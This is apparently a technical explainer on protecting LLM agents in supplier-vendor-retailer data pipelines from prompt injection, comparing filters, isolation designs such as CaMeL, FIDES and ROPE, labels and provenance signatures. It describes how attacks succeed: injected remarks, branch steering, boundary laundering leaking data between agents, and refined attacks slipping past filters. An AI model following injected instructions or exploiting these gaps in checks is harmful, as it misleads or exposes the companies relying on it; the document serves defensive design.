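At one minute per alarm, the vendor would need more than 80 hours of human work a day to check them all. The checkers would see hundreds of legitimate delivery notices for every attack, and would probably start approving flagged messages without reading them. Alarms are easier to check in a chat assistant, because the user is already there and can be asked about a single odd document.

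Automated transfers need a rule for handling flagged records that no person has reviewed. If the software blocks them all, about 5,000 legitimate orders, invoices and delivery notices fail to arrive each day, and some customers will ask the vendor to turn the filter off. If the software only logs the alarm and lets the record through, the filter protects nobody. The vendor could also deliver a flagged record without its free text, so that the retailer still gets the quantity and date while the remarks are held for a person to review. A false alarm then does much less harm, though the retailer may learn too late about a condition in the remarks.

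Adding a second filter reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose the second filter has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently. If the software acts only when both filters raise an alarm, false alarms fall to about 25 a day, but the pair catches just 98% of attacks. If either alarm is enough, the pair misses one attack in 10,000, but false alarms rise to nearly 10,000 a day. Real filters also tend to make the same mistakes. Two filters trained on the same known attacks may both miss a new one, and an unusual but honest email may set off both.

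### Is 99% a failing grade?

Willison objects that an attacker will keep looking for the 1% of attacks that a 99% filter misses. In the example, the filter misses one hostile record every ten days even if nobody tries to evade it. An attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it. Anthropic similarly says that an email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarizes it. A middleware vendor is likely to run the same filter for all its customers, so a message that gets past it for one retailer will probably get past it for others.

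The strongest coding test supports Willison. Anthropic's filters cut the share of successful attempts from 57% to 13%, but at least one of the 200 attempts still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the filters.

Most attackers are not like Shade, however, and a filter trained on known attacks should stop many of the crude injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web. Filters can also alert a security team to an attack in progress. When someone discovers a new technique, the vendor can update its filter for all its customers at once. In the browser test, Anthropic's filters and its check on the agent's actions together stopped every attack, though the attacks had not been adapted to these combined defenses.

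The developers of these defenses acknowledge their limits. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Microsoft calls Spotlighting and Prompt Shields probabilistic defenses, which lower the chance of a successful attack but don't rule it out. Microsoft prefers defenses that can guarantee a result, and tries to design its products so that a successful injection does no harm.

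That seems the right place for a filter in integration middleware. A filter is worth having if a missed attack would mean a misleading remark in an order record and the vendor can tolerate the false alarms. It does not justify letting the retailer's agent look up any account and email anyone without review, because with those permissions a single missed attack could do serious harm. Limiting the permissions reduces that harm even when the filter misses an attack.

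## Can a pipeline be built so that an injected instruction can do little harm?

A company can limit the harm by separating the model that reads outside text from the component that decides what to do. An injected instruction may still fool the reading model, but that model can't send email or look up accounts. In published tests, such designs stopped all or nearly all attacks, though usually some tasks went unfinished as a result. They don't stop a supplier from lying in a field it is allowed to fill in. They also fail if a company trusts text from its vendor that the vendor received from somebody else.

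### The principle and six patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents can be made reliably safe with current models, so they restrict what the agent can do. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action, meaning one that harms the system or its surroundings. The agent's output must also be safe, so it shouldn't, for example, carry private data out in a link or steer another agent that reads it later. This last requirement is hard to meet in middleware, because the vendor's models write text for other systems to read.

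| Pattern | How it works | What an injection in the data can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, since the model doesn't read the data |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside data | Change the content of a planned action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call handles each document, and a later step combines the restricted results | Distort the result for its own document |
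| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another without tools reads outside text | Distort the values that the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and uses other models to read text | Distort the values that the program handles |
| Context minimization | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Little changes, because this pattern targets hostile users |

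### Patterns that suit a data pipeline

An integration vendor can process each message in its own fresh model call. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that searches a company's files for invoices and emails them to the accounting department. If one model reads all the files, a single hostile file can redirect the whole job. With map-reduce, each call reads one file and returns only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. An attacker can still get a hostile file counted as an invoice, but could have achieved that by supplying a real invoice. The step that combines the answers must be ordinary code, or a model that receives only restricted values such as numbers.

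In the late delivery example, this would stop one supplier's message from altering another supplier's record and would remove hostile text from the model's context after one use. In *AGENTSYS*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of leaving such text in the context. In undefended tasks with four tool calls, an injection succeeded 60.5% of the time when it arrived with the first result, 15.4% with the second and 5.9% with the third. An early injection probably succeeds more often because the agent rereads it at every later step.

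Committing to a plan before reading any data also suits middleware. If a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss, the assistant can commit to reading the calendar and sending one email to that address. Text in a calendar entry could change the body of the email, but it couldn't add a recipient. Many integration workflows already have such a plan, because a person laid out the steps during setup.

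A short list of permitted steps isn't always safe, though. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits only to finding and moving files. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public drive. The software has to restrict each step's inputs as well as the choice of steps.

Simon Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in 2023. Its quarantined reading model has no tools and can only return an answer. Software can require that answer to be a number, a date or a choice from a list, so it can't contain a sentence. If the planning model needs to use a longer value, it can work with a placeholder. Ordinary software inserts the real value when the email goes out, so the planning model never reads it.

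### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines a fixed plan, a quarantined model and a check on every tool call. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) describes how the parts fit together. Suppose an employee of the retailer asks an agent to read a supplier's latest message and email the new delivery date to the buyer responsible for the order.

1. A trusted planning model sees the request and the descriptions of the tools, but no outside data. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the message, extracts the order number and date, looks up the buyer and sends the email.
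2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the message.
3. When the program needs facts from the message, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which returns the order number and the date.
4. The interpreter stores these values with tags that record where they came from and who may read them. Anything computed from the values inherits the tags.
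5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tool, its inputs and their tags. For example, it might allow an email to an address in the retailer's own directory and refuse one to an address taken from the message.

If the supplier's message contains an instruction to send out the customer list, nothing happens, because no line of the program reads the customer list. The message can only affect the order number and the date.

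The policy check is necessary because a program can leak data while running exactly as written. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an agent with a quarantined model but no tags. An injection makes the quarantined model quote private notes in an email reply, which the plan then sends. With CaMeL's tags, the interpreter treats anything derived from the notes as private and blocks the email. The paper also describes a smaller leak, in which an attacker who can see the contents of refused requests may learn something from them, so a refusal should name only the tool.

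*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves, for a formal model of such systems, that changing data the software labels as untrusted cannot change any value it later accepts as trusted. CaMeL's actual interpreter falls short of this guarantee because, according to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), it can miss a dependency when an untrusted value decides which part of the program runs.

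### How many tasks an isolated agent completes

Wen and colleagues reran CaMeL and several other designs on the AgentDojo benchmark using GPT-4o-mini. The table also includes AgentSys, their own design.

| Design | Tasks completed when not under attack | Attacks that succeeded | Tokens used, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 63.5% | 30.7% | 0.82 |
| CaMeL | 30.0% | 0% | 6.09 |
| Progent | 63.4% | 7.2% | 2.60 |
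| DRIFT | 58.5% | 1.3% | 2.37 |
| AgentSys | 64.4% | 0.8% | 3.25 |

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports almost the same result for CaMeL, which completed 29 of 97 tasks and let none of 629 attacks succeed. SecureClaw, which lets the agent keep choosing its next step as it works, completed 59 of the tasks, but some attacks on it succeeded.

Both reruns came from developers of competing designs. GPT-4o-mini is also an old, small model, and CaMeL requires it to write a correct program for data it can't see. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested newer models on 112 multi-agent tasks. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points over five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The researchers first had to add the format of each tool's output to its description, because the planning model writes code to read that output before seeing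 any of it. An integration vendor would already have this information, since its connectors depend on it.

The strongest models also resist ordinary injections without CaMeL. In a separate test of 949 attacks, GPT-5.5 followed none and Fable 5 followed 1.5%, while the older GPT-4.1 followed 36.1%. With the strongest models, CaMeL's small improvement against a fixed set of known attacks is probably not worth a 13-point drop in completed tasks. But attackers who adapt do much better against models and filters, as Anthropic's coding tests showed. More persuasive wording doesn't help them add a step to a CaMeL program, because the planning model never reads the injected text.

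### AgentSys and other successors

Unlike CaMeL, AgentSys lets the main agent decide its next step after seeing results. Before calling a tool, the main agent declares the fields it expects back, such as a name and an email address. The tool's raw output goes to a short-lived worker agent that sees neither the user's request nor the main agent's history. The worker extracts and returns the fields, and the software discards everything else.

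If a worker asks for a further tool that changes something or sends data out, another model, which doesn't see the outside text, compares the request with the user's original task. If that model refuses, the worker deletes anything in the outside text that looks like an instruction and tries again, up to a fixed limit. When Wen and colleagues removed both the check and the deletion step and kept only the separate workers, attacks succeeded 2.2% of the time and the agent completed 56.1% of its tasks.

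AgentSys gives a weaker guarantee than CaMeL because its main agent reads the returned fields, some of which contain text. The software also accepts any answer in JSON, a common format for structured data, even if the answer doesn't match the declared fields. When Wen and colleagues used a program to refine the attacks against AgentSys, the success rate rose from 0.8% to 2.1% overall, and to 6.9% on banking tasks.

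Before CaMeL's program starts, CaMeLoT converts it into a map of every path it could take and checks that map against rules about the whole run. A retailer could require, for instance, that no email goes out until software has matched the order number to an open order. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives that path and tries to repair the program. Checking first avoids starting a long task that would fail at its last step. The map simplifies loops, so the check may reject some safe programs.

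Google has used part of the idea in its Chrome browser. The model that plans the agent's actions still reads web pages, which Google acknowledges makes it vulnerable to injection. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks the planned actions. In Chrome's auto browse feature, according to Google Cloud, the critic sees only a description of each proposed action and can veto it. Chrome also limits the agent to websites relevant to the task and, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Fortifies Chrome Agentic AI Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, asks users for confirmation. Google names the dual LLM pattern and CaMeL as partial inspirations. Chrome's version is less strict than either, because hostile text can still influence the plan and the critic has to recognize a bad action to block it.

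### The late delivery example with fewer permissions

Least privilege means giving each component only the permissions its job requires. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that an agent never have more access than its user, and have less wherever possible. The table shows how this rule and the patterns above apply to the supplier, the vendor and the retailer.

| Step | Permissions | What passes to the next step | What an injected line could still do |
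|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's extraction model | Reads one message, has no tools | Order number, quantity, date, and a reason from a fixed list | Put false values in the record |
| Vendor's routing model | Reads one message, has no tools | One category from a fixed list | Send the message to the wrong queue |
| Vendor's summary model | Reads one message, has no tools | Plain text without links, for people only | Mislead an employee who reads it |
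| Vendor's connector | Ordinary code with a token that can update only delivery fields on open orders | The checked fields | Deliver the false values |
| Retailer's planning model | Reads the typed fields but not the summary, and can look up the buyer for that order | A choice among planned steps | Trigger a planned step with a false value |
| Retailer's email step | Ordinary code that writes only to the buyer or to the supplier's address on file | A template containing the order number, quantity and date | Put false values in the email |

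The connector has to check that the order belongs to the supplier whose mailbox or account the message came from. Otherwise an injected line could name a competitor's order and delay it. With that check, a hostile supplier can do roughly what it could do with a fixed mapping, which is lie about its own deliveries.

### False values and free text

A false value can do damage if it triggers an expensive step in the plan. Suppose the retailer's plan is to buy the missing goods from another supplier whenever a delivery falls short by more than 100 cartons. An injected line that changes the quantity from 400 to 40 would trigger an unnecessary purchase. The interpreter would allow it because the purchase is part of the plan.

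Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model wrote a program with many branches, and a quarantined model looked at the screen to determine which branch applied. An attacker couldn't add a branch, but a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement could lead the agent to the attacker's website. The researchers describe their remedies, which compare several readings of the same screen, as probabilistic. The retailer can do better by comparing the quantity with the carrier's tracking data and requiring a person's approval for purchases above a certain value.

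Free text is harder to handle because some of it has to reach the retailer. A record with only a quantity and a date would omit a condition such as the supplier's request to confirm by Friday. The retailer could have a quarantined model answer narrow questions about the text, such as whether the supplier wants a reply and by what date. The model would pass on a yes or no and a date, and software could alert an employee to read the rest.

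That employee may ask an AI assistant to explain the message. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that text from a quarantined model can contain another injection aimed at the reader's colleagues. A field meant for people is safe only if no assistant with wide permissions reads it, and the vendor cannot enforce that inside the retailer. EchoLeak reached private data through this kind of assistant.

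### Tasks whose plan depends on the data

In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, most of CaMeL's failures occurred because the planning model had committed to a plan too early. An ordinary agent can add a step when a result shows that it needs one, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the paths in its program. Some programs also continued with the wrong data. When an agent couldn't find records for the requested machine or period, it sometimes returned records for a similar one, and the program had no step to check for this.

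Plans grow quickly when the model has to anticipate everything, as it does in screen-based tasks. Programs for AgentDojo averaged about five tool calls and four branches, while the programs Foerster and colleagues used for computer tasks averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches. About half of each of these longer plans consisted of alternatives that a given run never used. Even with this much planning, the strongest models kept at most 57% of their normal performance.

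*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested several designs on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks often depend on information the agent finds along the way. GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of tasks with no defense, 18.3% with DRIFT and 6.7% with Progent, although Progent had barely lowered its completion rate on AgentDojo. The paper's own design, also called ROPE, restricts where sensitive values may come from instead of fixing the steps in advance. With it, the model completed 36.7% of tasks, and 0.3% of attacks succeeded.

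Routine middleware loses less from a fixed plan than a general assistant does, because the vendor handles the same few kinds of message every day and a person can write the plan once and test it. This also avoids most of the extra tokens that these defenses use. In the AgentDojo rerun, CaMeL used about seven times as many tokens as an undefended agent and AgentSys about four times as many, partly because models had to plan or check each new task. In a human-written workflow, the quarantined extraction is a model call that the vendor already makes. An employee would still have to handle unusual messages, so a company that bought an agent for those would lose much of the benefit it paid for.

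### A partner that does not isolate

Isolating each agent doesn't make the whole chain safe. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent read the applicant database, which contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent received the result and didn't follow the instruction, but it pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the entire request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

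The researchers call this boundary laundering. They prove that a system with at least two agents and one untrusted source can fail this way even if each agent is secure on its own, as long as the agents can include one tool's result in a request to another. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two separate channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The other carries data, which the receiving agent's planning model never sees. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL lowered task completion by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

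In these tests one team controlled all the agents, and one agent always called another directly. Multi-CaMeL does not yet cover message queues or agents that communicate as equals, both of which are closer to how companies exchange data. It also requires the sender's software to keep its tags intact, and a retailer can't check how its vendor's software works. (The next section covers ways to carry such records between companies.)

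The retailer can still protect its own systems by treating everything from the vendor as untrusted, including fields that arrive with a valid token. A careless vendor could then pass on false values but not commands. If only the vendor isolates its models, the retailer has less protection, because its agent may read a remarks field or summary and has the permissions to act on it. Isolation therefore helps most at the company whose agent can act, whatever its partners do.

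### The Rule of Two and human approval

Meta published a simpler guideline, the "Agents Rule of Two", in October 2025. Under this rule, an agent should be able to do no more than two of three things in one session: process untrusted input, access private data or sensitive systems, and change something or communicate with the outside. If a task requires all three, a person or another reliable check has to supervise the agent. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but it also covers harmful changes such as canceling an order.

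The rule is easy to apply to a single agent, and a manager can use it without understanding interpreters or tags. It can be misleading when systems are chained together. The vendor's summary model reads untrusted text but satisfies the rule because it has no tools. The retailer's agent can look up accounts and send email, and it also satisfies the rule if the retailer treats the vendor's records as trusted. Together, the two systems have all three properties. A retailer should therefore treat the supplier's text as untrusted input to its own agent, however many systems the text has passed through.

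Human approval is the usual safeguard when an agent needs all three. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this a fairly light burden for an email assistant, since the user has just asked for the email and expects to see it. The burden is heavier in an automated pipeline, where nobody is waiting for the result. If the retailer's agent sends 2,000 emails a day and a person spends 30 seconds reviewing each, the reviews take almost 17 hours a day.

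Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired reviewers may approve unsafe actions. They cite research on mental fatigue and on privacy notices in apps, which people ignore once they find them annoying. Neither line of research measured people approving an agent's actions, so it's unclear how quickly reviewers' attention fades when they do this. Many users don't review actions at all, as in most of the coding sessions that Liu and colleagues observed through their decoy routers.

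Isolation makes approval more practical by reducing the number of decisions. A person can approve the workflow once, when the company sets it up. Software can then send template emails to addresses on file and ask for approval only when a message contains free text, goes to a new address or triggers a large purchase. If that applies to 2% of the 2,000 emails, the review takes 20 minutes a day. The reviewer needs to see the recipient, the full text and the supplier's original message. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that even a careful reader can miss data hidden in invisible characters, so software should remove those characters before asking for approval.

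## Can data carry a reliable record of its origin from one company to the next?

So far it can only partly do this. A company can verify who sent it a message, and software inside one company can track outside data and stop it from triggering actions. But the record of origin usually disappears when the data enters another company's systems, and companies don't appear to have a common way to pass it on.

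Provenance is a record of where data came from and what happened to it on the way. Knowing the origin of data isn't enough to decide what the data should be allowed to influence. Ma and colleagues give the example of a signed advertisement. The signature proves who wrote it, but the user never asked the agent to act on it.

### Labels and the rule for combining them

Information-flow control, an idea from the 1970s, limits what a piece of data may influence. It labels data, carries the labels through every computation and blocks actions that the labels forbid. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents in FIDES, a Microsoft research system.

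The simplest label has two values, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). A result is only as trusted as its least trusted input. With the symbol ⊔ for combining two labels, the rule is:

T ⊔ T = T  T ⊔ U = U  U ⊔ U = U

Another kind of label lists who may read the data. When software combines two documents, only those on both lists may read the result. Suppose the supplier, the vendor and the retailer may read a price list, while the carrier, the vendor and the retailer may read a table of freight rates. Only the vendor and the retailer may then read a comparison of the two.

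In an ordinary program, the code shows which inputs went into each output. With a language model, this can't be known for certain, so FIDES gives a model's answer the combined label of everything the model read. If the retailer's agent reads a supplier's message, its next decision counts as untrusted even if the message had no effect on it.

As in CaMeL, ordinary software compares the labels with a policy before each tool call. Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules. An action with consequences, such as canceling an order, may go ahead only if the decision and its inputs are trusted. Data may be sent out only if every recipient is on the data's list of readers. The second rule limits what a message sent by an injection can reveal, but it doesn't prevent the injection from sending one.

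### How FIDES works and what it costs

Under these rules alone, an agent can do very little after reading one outside email. FIDES avoids this limit by giving the planning model placeholders for untrusted values, as in the dual LLM pattern. Unlike a CaMeL program, a FIDES agent can choose its next step after each result. It can also open a placeholder and read the value, but its later decisions are then untrusted.

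When a task depends on what a message says, the agent can get a restricted answer from a quarantined model. FIDES adds the answer's type to its label. A policy might then let a yes or no influence an action, because it carries so little information, while still barring free text from the same message.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo with GPT-4o, leaving out these restricted answers. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, no injections succeeded against either agent. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when it was not under attack.

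| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues report that the checks lower task completion by 4.5 to 16.2 percentage points, which is the difference between the two FIDES rows. A company deciding whether to adopt FIDES would instead compare it with the ordinary agent it already has, and that loss is 16 to 46 points. Stronger models reduce this loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Some of the failures were intended, because many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent.

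The perfect security score depends on correct labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company has no such list of attacks and must work out for itself which fields outsiders can write to, such as the description field of a lead in the Salesforce cases. As with CaMeL, an injection can still distort what the quarantined model returns.

### When most of the data comes from outside

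Untrusted labels spread quickly. Suppose that 5% of a company's records contain outside text, and that a summary draws on 20 records picked at random. The chance that at least one of them contains outside text is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

About 64% of the summaries would therefore be untrusted. If each summary drew on 50 records, the figure would be 92%. The problem would be much worse in integration middleware, because its purpose is to bring in data from outside. Every record in the late delivery example comes from a supplier, so a strict policy would stop the retailer's agent from acting on any of them.

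Labeling each field separately limits how far the untrusted label spreads. An order number that the retailer generated can stay trusted even if the remarks next to it are not. This takes more work, and one wrongly labeled field can let an injection through. Restricting the model's answers, for example to yes or no, also helps, though branch steering remains possible.

Costa and colleagues mention a method that identifies which messages influenced a model's answer, then generates the answer again from those messages alone. The new answer can have a less restrictive label because the model read fewer messages to produce it. Ma and colleagues object to defenses that let a model judge which flows of data to allow, since injected text may influence that judgment too.

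A person can also endorse untrusted data, which changes its label to trusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email containing a ten-item to-do list. If the user endorses the email, the agent can carry out all ten tasks. Otherwise the user has to approve each one. Endorsement saves effort, but a single mistake can do more harm, because a user who misses one hostile line approves it along with the rest.

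Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called Prudentia, which adds endorsement to FIDES and tells the planning model the policies so that it can avoid steps that would need approval. They argue that the fair baseline is an agent that asks a person to approve every action with consequences, as many coding tools do. With o3-mini, such an agent completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without human help. Adding labels raised this to 35.5%, while FIDES completed 50.1% and Prudentia 59.1%. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES but completed slightly fewer tasks overall.

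This is a good argument for companies that already require approvals. It is weaker for a company whose agent sends email without review, because labels would add interruptions. The researchers also assumed that people would approve legitimate requests and stop malicious ones, though tired reviewers may not. They decided against letting users release private data in bulk, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the recipient and the situation.

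### Checking where each value came from

ROPE, a design by Ma and colleagues that restricts where sensitive values may come from, handles the spread of untrusted labels differently. The agent may read anything, and software checks only the values the agent puts into sensitive tool calls.

Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request, but no outside data, and sets a rule for each sensitive input, such as the recipient of a payment. The rule may accept values from the request itself, from a source that the user named and the platform can authenticate, or from the user's own protected records. While the agent works, ordinary software records where each piece of text came from. Before the agent sends data or changes anything, the software checks that each sensitive input appears in full in an accepted source.

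Suppose an employee of the retailer asks an agent to pay a carrier to the account listed in the retailer's payment records. If the carrier's latest email gives a different account number, ROPE blocks a payment to that number. Ma and colleagues prove that, for a given value, rewording the untrusted text can't change ROPE's decision. In tests with four models on AgentDyn, attacks succeeded 0.2% to 0.3% of the time, and agents completed up to 84% as many tasks as they did without a defense. Attacks succeeded little more often when a program refined them against ROPE.

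Across AgentDojo and AgentDyn, 51 of the standard attacks got through. In 23, the harm was in the agent's reply to its own user, such as a recommendation for the attacker's hotel. In 21, it was in text the agent sent to a legitimate recipient, such as a phishing link in a message to a colleague. ROPE doesn't check free text of this kind. In the other seven, the user had let a sensitive value be determined entirely by content an attacker could write.

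ROPE also blocks some legitimate requests. In one test, a user asked the agent to collect an electricity bill from a website and pay it. The account number appeared only in the bill, which an attacker could have altered, so ROPE refused the payment. A retailer would have the same problem with a new supplier's first invoice. A person would have to confirm the account once and add it to the company's records.

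The model that sets the rules has to be capable. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time when Claude Opus 4.8 set the rules and 5.8% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash did. When the model was prevented from loosening any default rule, no attacks succeeded, but with the cheaper models the agent completed only 15% to 18% of its tasks.

### Labels with more than one owner

FIDES and ROPE both assume that one organization sets the policy, but the supplier, the vendor and the retailer have no common authority that could set it. Myers and Liskov (1997), in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, designed labels for parties that share data without fully trusting each other. Their approach became known as the decentralized label model.

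A label in this model names each owner of the data and the readers that the owner allows. The comparison of prices and freight rates would have this label:

{supplier: supplier, vendor, retailer; carrier: carrier, vendor, retailer}

Only a party on every owner's list may read the data, so the vendor and the retailer can read the comparison. Each owner can add readers to its own list but can't change anyone else's. If the supplier adds the carrier to its list, the carrier can read the comparison too, because the carrier is already on its own list.

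One of Myers and Liskov's examples is a medical study in which researchers analyze patient data with another organization's statistics package. The result depends on both the patient data and the package's private database, so it carries restrictions from the researchers and the package's owners. The owners can lift their restriction on the result without releasing the database. The researchers can later lift theirs and publish the result if nobody could identify a patient from it.

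The 1997 model controls who may read data, but defending against injections means controlling what data may influence. Costa and colleagues describe a corresponding label that lists everyone who could have written any part of the data. Combining two pieces of data combines their lists. If the vendor summarizes the supplier's email and the carrier's tracking data, the summary's label names both companies. The retailer could then let the summary change the expected date of that delivery but not trigger a payment. Such a label is probably more useful in middleware than a simple "untrusted" label, which would apply to nearly everything.

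Myers and Liskov assumed a reliable way to authenticate the parties and a trusted platform to run the code. In a chain of companies, the platform belongs to the vendor. The supplier can attach a label to its price list but can't see whether the vendor's software enforces it.

### Evidence of who produced the data

Lineage records describe how data came about. W3C PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, links data to the activities that produced it and to the people or organizations responsible. It could record that the vendor produced a particular delivery record by running an extraction step on a supplier's email. OpenLineage, an open format for data pipelines, lets each job report its inputs and outputs as it runs.

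If the vendor finds a faulty mapping, it can use these records to look up which datasets the mapping affected and which customers received them. But neither format guarantees that a record is true or complete, because the vendor's software writes the record and may leave out a step or name the wrong source.

A digital signature is stronger evidence, because only the holder of a private key can produce it. Email has a widely used signature system, DKIM, in which the sender's mail system signs a message and the recipient's system checks the signature. The vendor can use DKIM to confirm that a delivery notice came from the supplier's domain, but not that an employee of the supplier wrote it.

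*Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to answers from language models, which an LLM router could otherwise change. Signing every character would cause false alarms, because legitimate routers reorder fields and alter spacing. The paper's system, sign-c, instead extracts the tool calls and the model's reason for stopping and puts them into a standard form. It then signs a fingerprint of the result together with the session, the turn and a fingerprint of the request. A small program next to the agent checks the signature before the agent acts. This program must already have a record that the provider signs its answers, since a malicious router could otherwise remove the signature undetected.

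In tests, sign-c rejected every altered answer and none of 694 genuine ones. It added a median of 2.97 milliseconds per call, or 0.0167% of the time the model took to respond. The tests included reordered fields and changed spacing, but not routers that reassemble an answer from pieces or convert it from one provider's format to another's.

This design doesn't sign ordinary text. If the vendor's model gives a quantity of 240 cartons in a tool call, a router can't change the number undetected, but it could still rewrite the model's summary. The provider also has to take part. As Wu and colleagues note, the protection depends on which parts of an answer are signed and which signers the customer trusts.

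A valid signature shows only where a tool call came from, not whether it is harmless. If the retailer's agent follows an injected instruction, its model still writes the resulting tool call, so sign-c would sign it like any other.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* describes a router called AEGIS that needs no help from the model provider. The part that handles customers' text runs in a hardware enclave, an area of a computer that even its operator can't read or change. In a process called attestation, the hardware issues a signed statement containing a fingerprint of the code in the enclave. The customer's software compares this fingerprint with the expected one before sending any text. Billing and the choice of provider account stay outside the enclave.

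AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to small requests. The same code took 3.7 milliseconds without the enclave, so the enclave added about two. The delay grew to 183 milliseconds for a 4-megabyte request, and opening a session took another 12 milliseconds. A supplier's email is much smaller than 4 megabytes, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle for either AEGIS or sign-c.

Attestation shows which code is running, but somebody still has to check that the code is safe. AEGIS limits the trusted code to 851 lines to make this check easier. In a test with ten flaws planted in that code, one coding agent found eight and another found all ten. The operator can still see the length and timing of messages, which may reveal some of their content. Like sign-c, the enclave protects only one part of the data's route. It can deliver the model's answer to the vendor unchanged, but it doesn't show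 the retailer what the vendor then did with it.

### What gets lost between companies

In the late delivery example, the vendor may know from a DKIM signature that the supplier's domain sent the email, but the retailer learns this only if its order system has a field for the supplier's verified address. FIDES stores its labels in a metadata field attached to each tool result. A program not written to read that field may ignore it, and a fixed mapping that copies only named fields would drop it.

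ROPE has the same difficulty because it needs the origin of each value when it checks a tool call. Ma and colleagues note that many platforms hold some of this information, such as the identity of an authenticated sender, but that coverage is uneven and the software has to carry the information through to the check.

Even if labels survive the transfer, two companies may use the same label differently. The vendor might mark a record as trusted because it came from a known supplier and passed a format check, while the retailer might use "trusted" for data that can trigger a payment. Companies would do better to exchange facts, such as who wrote the original message and which steps changed it, and let the recipient decide which actions the data can trigger.

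Companies also have little reason to mark their own data as untrusted. A supplier that did so would have its orders held for review while its competitors' orders went through, and the vendor would get complaints from both sides. An attacker would choose the most trusted label available. The retailer therefore has to assign labels itself, based on what it can verify, and treat unlabeled data as untrusted.

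### Whether any standard covers this

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the most obvious place for a common label, since many agents already receive outside data through it. Five proposals for new annotations or related features were open in March, according to the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The one on trust and sensitivity, still a draft at that point, came from GitHub and OpenAI staff who had found gaps while running MCP in their own products. Under the draft, a session's sensitivity could rise as new data arrived but never fall, much like the rule for combining labels in FIDES.

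The server would supply these labels, so a dishonest server could supply false ones. The protocol's designers saw the same problem with the existing annotations, which describe what a tool does. One of them argued that software should ignore annotations from servers it doesn't trust. The new labels would mostly help honest companies that want to pass on what they know. A group is now working on the proposals, but it can only make recommendations, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation.

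Signatures for MCP messages are at an even earlier stage. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a cryptographic security layer for the protocol, but it is one person's draft with no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force, and it was due to expire in September 2026 unless renewed. The need is well known, and the Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) lists missing integrity and verification controls among the threats to MCP systems.

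Other standards cover parts of the problem. Agent2Agent, Google's 2025 protocol for communication between agents, lets an operator sign its agent's description. This helps another company check which agent it is dealing with, but not where the text in that agent's messages came from. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, advises developers to separate and identify outside content, but doesn't define a label that another company's software could read. NIST, the US standards institute, includes a control in its main security catalog for attaching security attributes to data that systems exchange, but leaves each organization to define the attributes.

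Some labels do pass between companies. Security teams mark threat reports with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of color codes for how widely recipients may share a report. It works because people read the codes and choose to follow them, and it doesn't cover whether an agent may act on the contents. No label scheme for that purpose appears to be in general use between companies.

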